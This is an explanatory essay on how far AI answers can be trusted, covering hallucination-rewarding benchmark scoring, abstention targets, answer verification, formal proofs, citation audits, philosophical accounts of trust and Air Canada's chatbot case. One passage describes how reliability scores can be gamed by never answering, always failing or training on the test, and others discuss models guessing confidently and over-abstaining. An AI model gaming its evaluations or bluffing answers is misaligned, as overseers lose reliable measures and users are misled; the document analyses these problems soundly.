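Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. But developers also want high benchmark scores, and a typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing can only help the score under this system. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but even there an honest "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

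They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer would earn one point, an abstention none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the chance that the answer is correct, is greater than the target t. To get the best score, a model should therefore answer when p is above t and abstain when it is below. A wrong answer loses one point at a target of 50%, three at 75%, and nine at 90%. The paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 75% as two points.

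Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. On the other 30, a cautious model abstains, while a guessing model answers and gets six right. The penalty determines which of them scores higher:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 50% | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 75% | 3 | 70 | 4 |
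| 90% | 9 | 70 | −140 |

Earlier tests had also penalised wrong answers, but few stated the penalty to the model. Kalai and colleagues think this omission matters because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. They would also put the targets into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. Researchers could then check whether a model's error rate falls as it should when the target rises, a property Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. The model has to abstain at the right times but doesn't have to state a percentage.

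The argument about incentives is sound, because under ordinary scoring a guess can't lower a model's score. It is less certain how much of the problem comes from scoring, because Kalai and colleagues offer proofs and a survey of benchmarks but no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and trained a model that guessed less.

Confident errors do not always come from missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidates, and separate questions tested whether they could recall the facts behind the choice. At a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly in 19% of the cases where it could recall both facts. At a high setting, this fell to under 3%. The models' confidence did not reliably identify these errors. It was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it was often still high, and one DeepSeek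 model's average confidence was almost the same for both. A confidence target would not stop a model from giving these answers if it mistakenly rated them as meeting the target.

### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise guessing. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for abstaining. This is the same as Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a target of 50%.

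When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the strong results of Anthropic's models to a low hallucination rate, and the similarly strong results of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to more correct answers.

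Scores have risen considerably since then, but newer models have not always guessed less. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5, but also gave a wrong answer more often when it did not know the right one. The two models had the same net score. The table shows results per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated from the published rates. It also includes the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

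| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original set | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original set | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised set | 79 | About 12 | About 9 | 67 |

Compared with Fable 5, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 1.8 more wrong ones. The two changes cancel out if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer who loses more from a false citation than they gain from a true one would be better off with the older model. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that its net score was seven points higher than its predecessor's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

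Fable 5.2's result is a clear improvement. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test can't explain the higher score. When Fable 5.2 gives a full answer to a question on the test, it is right about 87% of the time.

The hallucination rate in these reports is easy to misread because a model with a lower rate can give more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including abstentions. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 did not get 21 right, and it gave wrong answers to about 12 of those, so its rate is a little over half. A model that got only 20 of 100 questions right and had a hallucination rate of 20% would give 16 wrong answers.

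A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on a September list from Artificial Analysis, with a rate of 1% on the original questions. It is a very small model that can't know much about law or medicine, so it probably abstained on most questions.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 now have the lowest rate, at 4%. Their net scores are outside the top three, the last of which is 64, so they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. But they got fewer than four questions in 100 wrong, against about 12 for Fable 5.2. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would fall to about −29, and either Gemini model would beat it by getting more than about 5% of the questions right. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned such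 a penalty. Still, a user who can't check answers and would be badly harmed by a wrong one has good reason to consider models other than the top-ranked one.

### Gaming, variety and too much caution

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the failures behind them. An agent can score perfectly on consistency by always failing, on calibration by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, and on avoiding hallucinations by never answering. Reporting accuracy, discrimination and the number of abstentions beside the score makes these tricks easy to spot.

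It is harder to notice when a developer has trained a model on the test itself. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that keep generating new wordings, data formats and tool failures. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that models gained from training on the public set.

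High scores could also encourage a company to deploy an agent too early. An agent might be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue something its user doesn't want. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and regard good scores as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

Another objection is that people sometimes want varied behaviour. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ten ideas every day is not much use, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would not. Training a model to be consistent might also discourage it from trying new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose.

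That reply works well for the steps an agent takes, but outcome consistency needs no exception because it depends on whether each run succeeds, not on whether the runs look alike. Someone using a brainstorming tool wants ideas that are different each time but always good.

The objection to abstention is more serious, because a cautious model also withholds right answers, and the user may find something worse elsewhere. The right amount of caution varies by user. A student preparing for a pub quiz might accept answers that are 60% likely to be right, while a pharmacist might want 99%. A stated confidence target could serve both, but only if the model can tell its likely errors from its other answers. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its confidence doesn't predict which tasks it gets right, declining 20 tasks in 100 will on average remove 16 successes and only four failures, and the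 agent will still be wrong on a fifth of the tasks it accepts. Most of the agents on τ-bench were close to this position.

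## The view that trust should depend on whether an answer can be checked

When a system's confidence doesn't show which of its answers are wrong, a user can still look for evidence outside the system. If a stranger suggests a combination for a padlock, the owner doesn't need to know how often the stranger is right, because trying the combination will show whether it works. Some people who build and study AI similarly reason that a system whose answers users can easily check may serve them better than a more accurate one whose answers they can't check.

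Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this idea to software. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. If it rejects the proof, the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model.

Fok and Weld give a more extreme example. An AI system sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the system's right answers and classifies the other images unaided. Avery's accuracy rises to 82%, which is the system's 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%. Anyone who judged the system by its accuracy would have discarded it. But for every 100 explanations Avery inspects, Avery gains just two right answers and avoids classifying ten images, so the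 system is useful only if inspecting an explanation is very quick.

### Explanations that let people check

Many AI systems show an explanation with their advice, such as highlighted words or written reasons. Researchers hoped these explanations would help people and AI systems do better together than either does alone, but in most experiments they did not. Fok and Weld think this is because most explanations describe how a system reached its answer, while a person making a decision needs to find out whether the answer is right.

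In one task, people have to say whether a maze has a way out. If the system answers "yes" and draws a path, a person can trace it and confirm the answer much faster than they could solve the maze. In another task, the system judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. In Fok and Weld's example, the system answers "positive" and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends up calling the film terrible. The highlighted words make the wrong answer look plausible, and the person has to read the whole review to find the mistake. A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, which may lead the person to reject the answer.

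Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, the person and the system together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the system's advice and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the line between the groups is not always clear. For example, they count written arguments about a long text as verifiable in an experiment where people could interact with the system, but as unverifiable in one where they couldn't. Five successes, some on puzzles and trivia, are also limited evidence for a general theory.

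If the theory is right, it answers Durán and Jongsma's objection that a doctor has to trust the program that produces an explanation. A user can check that a path through the maze leads to the exit without trusting the program that drew it, and the path doesn't have to reflect how the system solved the maze. But a failed check may not show that the answer is wrong. If the path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

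Later work suggests that making answers easier to check may not be enough. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits an AI system's answer and its source papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. In the study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the system less with the new interface, but they didn't change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues point to time pressure and the mental effort of using a cluttered screen as reasons. They measured reliance by how much of the text people changed, but someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct will also leave it alone. Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's theory reasonably well, since they expect an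 explanation to help only if it makes checking easy enough.

### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of a check and d the chance that the check catches an error. A user who doesn't check has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. A user who checks pays c and still suffers the loss if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected total is

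c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

The check pays if this total is lower than the expected loss without it, which is the case when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, the check has an 8% chance of catching an error (0.1 × 0.8), so it is worth doing when an error would cost more than $25. If the answer has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of catching an error falls to 1.6%, and the check is worth doing only when an error would cost more than $125.

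A user who follows this rule may therefore stop checking when the system improves. If an error costs $100, it makes sense to check every answer from a system that is 90% accurate and none from one that is 98% accurate. Out of 1,000 answers, the user acts on 20 wrong ones in either case, because checking catches 80 of the first system's 100 errors and the second system makes only 20. The user is better off with the more accurate system, because the uncaught errors cost $2,000 either way and checking the less accurate system's answers costs another $2,000.

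Under this rule, checking doesn't make trust unnecessary, because the user needs some idea of p to decide whether to check. A rough idea is often enough. With a $100 loss and the same $2 check, the user should check unless the answer is more than 97.5% likely to be right. But the user has to base that estimate on something, such as the system's record or its stated confidence, so this view depends partly on the two before it. The user can ignore p and check everything only when a check costs almost nothing.

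The rule also leaves out the harm a check does when it rejects a right answer. If the $2 check wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, and each wrongful rejection costs the user $20, then checking answers that are 90% likely to be right costs an extra 90 cents on average. The check then saves money only when a wrong answer would cost more than about $36, up from $25.

### From proofs to judgements

Some kinds of answer are much harder to check than others. The figures below are invented for comparison, with each answer given a 90% chance of being right.

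| Answer | Check | Cost | Errors caught | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | $0.10 | 100% | $1 |
| Computer code | Run existing tests | $1 | 70% | $14 |
| Claim with a linked source | Open and read the source | $2 | 80% | $25 |
| Medical or strategic judgement | Ask another specialist | $200 | 50% | $4,000 |

Proofs are among the easier answers to check, because checking one is routine even though finding it can be very hard. Checking wasn't always routine. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of that theorem took months of work to verify. In 2026, Claude spent 11 days writing a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It runs to 13 million lines, too many for anyone to review by hand, but nobody has to because Lean checks every step.

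Tests of computer code are easy to run, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, still finds a reported bug more convincing than a claim that software has been proved correct. A person can understand and confirm the bug report from a failed test, whereas a proof is a claim about every possible case, and one mistaken assumption can invalidate it.

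Judgements are among the more expensive answers to check, and sometimes no check can settle them. Fok and Weld draw on research on human groups that distinguishes problems with a demonstrable answer from questions of judgement. A group solves a demonstrable problem if one member finds the answer and can show the others that it is right, but on a question of judgement the members can only try to agree. A company deciding whether to enter a new market could pay for a second opinion, but if the two advisers disagree, it still won't know which is right. Even so, an expensive check can be worth buying. With the figures in the table, a second medical opinion is worth paying for if an error would do more than $4,000 of harm, as many medical errors do.

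### What a machine-checked proof leaves unproved

Formal verification applies this kind of proof to software. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

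The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB. They show that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). A proof checker called Rocq confirmed the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

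These guarantees are much stronger than testing could provide, but they don't show that the libraries are free of bugs. They cover only the parts of a library that the test programs use, and they concern crashes, not correct results. An image library that decoded every picture upside down could still pass. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired code, not to copies people may already have installed.

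The proofs also describe a model of a computer, with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Many real computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Researchers are already closing this gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

A harder problem is that somebody has to write down what the software should do. If this specification is wrong, code can be proved to match it and still do the wrong thing. Symbolic Software (2026), a company in a public dispute with the developer of a verified cryptographic library, reported that part of the library's specification used the wrong rounding constant. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake, because it only checks the code against the specification.

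Proofs greatly reduce how much people have to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. Lean checks the proof, but people still have to judge whether the 26,000 lines are right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this judgment has become the bottleneck because proofs are now easier to produce. For some software, nobody can write a full specification. Keles gives the example of a user interface, which depends on taste and on what users want.

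### Why a citation is not yet support

Most people who consult a chatbot want facts or advice, not proofs, and the usual way to check those is to look at a source. Answers often allude to a source, with a phrase such as "according to the official notice", without giving the user anything to open. In the chat records that Biswas and Lin studied, which end in 2025, 31.9% of the answers that users could have checked appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. Some links may have been lost when the chats were saved.

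When an answer includes a link, the linked page may not support the claim. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited said to do so. Overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

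Other audits have found quite different rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an older study by Wu and colleagues, in which about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported. The rates differ partly because some count individual statements and others count whole responses. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of lacking support, about 40% of responses with ten statements will contain at least one unsupported statement. The topics, the models and the standard of support also differed, so no single rate applies to every chatbot.

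Confirming that a source exists is a much weaker check than reading it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations from three models' answers to biomedical research questions, all of them to papers that exist. An AI judge found that 37.4% of the cited papers fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% didn't support it.

Reading the source doesn't always show whether an answer is right, either. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. They compared whole overviews, so an individual statement without support could still be more likely to be wrong. But a user who finds that a page doesn't support a claim learns only that they need to look elsewhere. Suppose this happens 43% of the time and the further search costs $6. The average cost of a check then rises from $2 to about $4.60,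 and for an answer that is 90% likely to be right, checking is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $57.

A user who checks every statement in an answer can also miss what it leaves out, such as a symptom that should send them to hospital. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness.

### When the user cannot check

Some answers can't be checked before the user has to act. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't wait to see whether it comes true, and the outcome depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. The harm from delay also belongs in c, since in an emergency a ten-minute check may do more harm than the error it would catch.

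Users can sometimes check part of an answer even when they can't check all of it. A doctor can't confirm in advance that a treatment will work for a particular patient, but can confirm the dose, the patient's allergies and the result of the trial the system cited. These checks are useful as long as the doctor remembers which part remains unchecked, because the dose may be correct for a drug the patient shouldn't be taking.

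A user may also lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Even the maze task requires people to know what counts as a valid path. Someone with an unfamiliar legal problem might open the cited judgment and not realise that it concerns a different kind of lease. If this user catches only 20% of errors instead of 80%, the $2 check is worth paying for only when more than $100 is at stake, rather than $25. The check may even do harm if it leaves the user more confident than before. Paying a lawyer $300 to catch 90% of errors makes sense when more than about $3,300 is at stake, but the user then has to trust the lawyer, as they would any expert. A lawyer who reviews advice about one tenant's lease helps only that tenant, while an expert who reviews a software specification can help everyone who uses the program.

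Asking a second AI is a much easier way to check an answer, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first system is right 90% of the time, and the second approves all its right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. An approved answer then has a 98% chance of being right. But the user can't tell from an approval whether the two models share many errors. If they learned the same errors from similar training text, the second might reject only 40% of the wrong answers, and the chance would fall to 94%.

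Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a fault in blockchain software that Claude missed in an ordinary review. An attempt to prove the code correct exposed it. AI classifiers that check citations also make mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues coded 100 statements by hand, and their AI classifier disagreed with the human coders on 19 of them. In 16 of those cases, it missed support that the coders had found. Running the same classifier again would probably repeat such errors. The researchers could correct their estimate only because people had checked a sample.

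Proof checkers can have bugs too, so the developers of Lean (2026) invite other people to write checkers independently, in different programming languages. When two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Similarly, a second AI is more useful if it gathers evidence the first didn't use, for instance by running the code or opening the cited page, than if it only reads the answer and gives an opinion.

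## The view that people and institutions must answer for the system

According to the fourth view of trustworthiness, an AI system deserves trust only if identifiable people or organisations owe duties to its users and must answer for its errors. A tenant who loses their home because of a lawyer's bad advice can sue the lawyer or complain to a regulator, but nobody can sue a chatbot. The view grew out of a long argument among philosophers about how trust differs from mere reliance.

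### Relying on habits and trusting people

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier held that to trust someone is to rely on their good will, not just on their habits, fears or wish for profit. The philosopher Immanuel Kant, for example, kept such regular hours that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he didn't keep his routine for their sake. Baier also observed that people can go on relying after they stop trusting. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may still buy there because they have no choice.

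Many later writers took from Baier the rule that only trust can be betrayed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier herself wrote, more mildly, that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". The milder version fits commercial dealings better. A passenger who gets wrong information from an airline's staff has hardly been betrayed, but the airline has let them down in a way that a stopped clock cannot.

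Good will may also be the wrong basis for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that people trust strangers without assuming any good will, and that a con artist relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore base trust on obligations or commitments instead. Their accounts extend more easily to companies, which can owe customers a duty without feeling anything towards them.

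### Whether "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. When people trust someone to do something, they are confident that the person will do it, believe the person is able to, and are vulnerable if the person doesn't. AI can meet these three conditions. But trust also requires that the other party could betray it, and that they act from good will or from a commitment to the person who trusts them. Current AI systems don't care about their users and can't bear moral responsibility for what they do.

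Some philosophers drop the last two conditions and define trust as a rational prediction that someone will do what is expected. Ryan replies that this definition describes reliance. It would imply that women can trust a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears legal sanctions.

On Ryan's account, machines can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, so a user could accept the argument and still rely on a chatbot exactly as much as before. Ryan's practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. If a self-driving car crashed because of faulty software, its manufacturer could try to blame the software's independent decisions. Ryan thinks people should rely on the technology and trust the company, much as eBay's customers rely on its website but trust eBay to deal with fraud. Making companies responsible may slow them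 down, but Ryan thinks safer products are worth the delay.

The worry about responsibility is sound, but it depends little on whether people call AI trustworthy. People call bridges safe and still blame the engineers when one collapses. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) also objects that Ryan applies standards from human relationships to AI without showing that they belong there. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* offers a simple compromise by treating talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

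### What a machine could owe its users

Other philosophers think AI itself can be trustworthy, in a sense that doesn't require good will. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) treat trust in AI as a separate notion that has core features in common with trust between people. In both cases, the person who trusts takes a risk, and the trusted party must be reliable, though reliability alone is not enough. Between people, for example, someone climbing a rickety ladder wants a colleague who can hold it steady and is also morally obliged not to let go on purpose. For AI, Zanotti and colleagues replace that obligation with safeguards such as fairness, transparency and human oversight.

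Zanotti and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer well in tests but does worse on dark skin. A hospital could find this problem by measuring accuracy separately for each skin tone, so the example is weaker than it looks. They also ask who is responsible when the diagnosis is wrong, which no measurement of accuracy can settle. The answer has to be a person or an organisation. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, therefore object that some of the required qualities, such as accountability, seem to belong to the people around the software.

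Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. An artefact's design function is what its designer meant it to do. Its etiological function is the useful thing that earlier examples of its type did, which helps explain why the type still exists. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses, since designers mean knives to cut and people kept making them because they did. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the norms that come with these functions.

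The two functions can conflict. Suppose a cancer-detecting program can't recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left them out. The program works as intended, but it fails an obligation that comes with its type, since such programs exist because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function, so they consider the program less trustworthy than one that finds simple tumours. They also use functions to explain why different systems need different qualities. A credit-scoring system should explain its decisions so that rejected applicants can improve their scores, but patients may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis.

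Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks Simion and Kelp's account works well for cancer diagnosis but is hard to extend to systems with other kinds of function. General-purpose chatbots raise a further difficulty. If a type of chatbot survived mainly because users enjoyed its flattery, flattery would seem to be part of its etiological function, and on their account a chatbot that flattered people into bad decisions would be meeting its obligations. Simion and Kelp could reply that only real benefits count, but they would then need a standard of benefit that doesn't come from the chatbot's history.

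In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues define trust in relation to a particular "contract" that the user expects the system to keep. The contract can be any useful behaviour, such as classifying images correctly or not discriminating by race. The user must believe that the system can keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. This trust is warranted only if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screen looks professional, the trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent, because making the tool less accurate would not change the doctor's trust.

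A contract to be correct also requires more than high average accuracy. Suppose a system predicts whether loan applicants will repay. Half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the system is right for 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second, so it is right half the time overall. A loan officer who knows this can accept its predictions for salaried applicants, reverse them for the self-employed and be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude from a similar case that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They like the term "contract" partly because it implies that the developer is obliged to deliver what users expect.

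### Trusting the institution around the system

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, assign that obligation to an institution. They model trustworthiness on the way people trust institutions, which demands more than reliability but doesn't require a full moral agent. On their account, a trustworthy AI system must be competent at its task, respond to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provide evidence that it does both.

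A benefits office that uses software to help decide who receives disability payments is competent if it usually identifies who is eligible. It is morally responsive if, for example, it makes allowances for a claimant who missed a deadline because they were in hospital. It could provide public evidence by publishing its error rates and the results of appeals. This evidence is especially important to claimants, who otherwise can't tell whether the office is as competent and fair as it says.

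Purves and colleagues apply their account only to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. It would cover an airline's refund agent but not a chatbot that answers a history question. They think trustworthiness isn't a suitable standard for systems that don't help make such decisions, so their account gives most chatbot users no guidance on what to look for.

Song and colleagues extend the assessment to four parts of a wider network: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the legal and social system that deals with harm. They don't let a high score in one area make up for a very low score in another. Their rule is

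V = Σ uⱼ(aⱼ), if every high-priority score aⱼ is at least τⱼ

where aⱼ is the network's score from 0 to 1 on a quality such as reliability or transparency, τⱼ is the minimum acceptable score in that setting, and uⱼ converts the score into a value. If any high-priority score falls below its minimum, the whole network is untrustworthy.

Song and colleagues test the rule on two imaginary systems for detecting breast cancer. One is 95% accurate, but its developers are not open about its faults, its doctors lack training and nobody is clearly liable for errors. The other is less than 70% accurate, but its developers are honest about its limits and the law protects patients. Both fail, and the less accurate system ranks lower because reliability is the first priority. They accept that many people may prefer the second system, and that the minimum scores are somewhat arbitrary.

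A judgment about the whole network is more useful to a regulator than to a patient. A regulator can refuse to approve the first system until the hospital trains its doctors, but a patient who has just received a result from that system learns only that the arrangements are poor and still doesn't know whether to believe the result.

### Where official requirements put accuracy

Governments also treat accuracy as only part of trustworthiness. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system should:

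- do its intended job correctly and keep doing so (validity and reliability)
- not endanger people, property or the environment
- withstand attacks and recover from unexpected events
- be open to scrutiny, with people who answer for it (accountability and transparency)
- let people understand how it works and what its output means
- protect people's privacy
- treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept under control

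Accuracy and robustness contribute to validity and reliability, which NIST regards as a necessary base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. An inaccurate system therefore can't earn trust by being open and fair. NIST wants developers to measure accuracy on realistic test sets, and suggests reporting results separately for different segments of the data. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics, because outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system is safe or fair. People harmed by a wrong output also often need transparency to obtain redress.

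NIST is less clear about how to combine the characteristics. It describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic, but it also expects organisations to make trade-offs between characteristics and accepts that some won't apply in every setting. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it.

The European guidelines that Metzinger criticised similarly place accuracy under "technical robustness and safety", one of seven requirements, and redress under another, accountability. When Jacovi and colleagues matched the requirements with techniques for explaining AI, they listed none for redress. Researchers don't agree on what trustworthiness includes. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that 21 mentioned transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, 12 accountability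 and only three reliability. In 34 of the papers, the researchers did not explicitly check that their measures of trustworthiness worked.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Three of its articles apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit:

| Article | What the system's provider must do |
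|---|---|
| 13: transparency | Give organisations that use the system instructions covering its accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make the system perform consistently throughout its life |

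Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy percentage, because the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose. Article 13 requires accuracy figures to be given to the employer or bank, but not to the applicant. These figures describe the system's general performance, so they may help a bank decide whether to buy the system, but they don't identify the applicants it has misjudged. Article 14 is more relevant to judging a particular output, but it depends on the overseer noticing that something is wrong.

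The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies can check the latest amended text for their current deadline.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An ordinary customer service chatbot generally falls outside the Act's high-risk category, so a customer who receives a wrong answer has to rely on other law. A Canadian case shows how this can work. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and then applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

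Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. In February 2024, the tribunal ruled that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

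Air Canada's defence was close to the evasion that Ryan feared, and the tribunal could reject it without deciding whether anyone can trust a chatbot. The ruling also bears on the view that trust should depend on checking. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have found the error by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of an airline's website against another. That seems sensible, since the airline can correct its chatbot once, while every customer would have to check separately.

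The case is a limited precedent because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also found Air Canada liable for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore escape liability for an occasional error, and the customer would bear the loss. To prevent this, Song and colleagues propose strict liability, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. They suggest that developers, manufacturers and the professionals who use a system should share that liability.

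### What compensation leaves undone

Moffatt won about 15 months after asking the question. The ruling repaired most of the harm but came too late to help Moffatt recognise the wrong answer when buying the tickets. Moffatt also had to discover the error, keep a record of the chat and pursue a small claim for more than a year, and many people would have given up.

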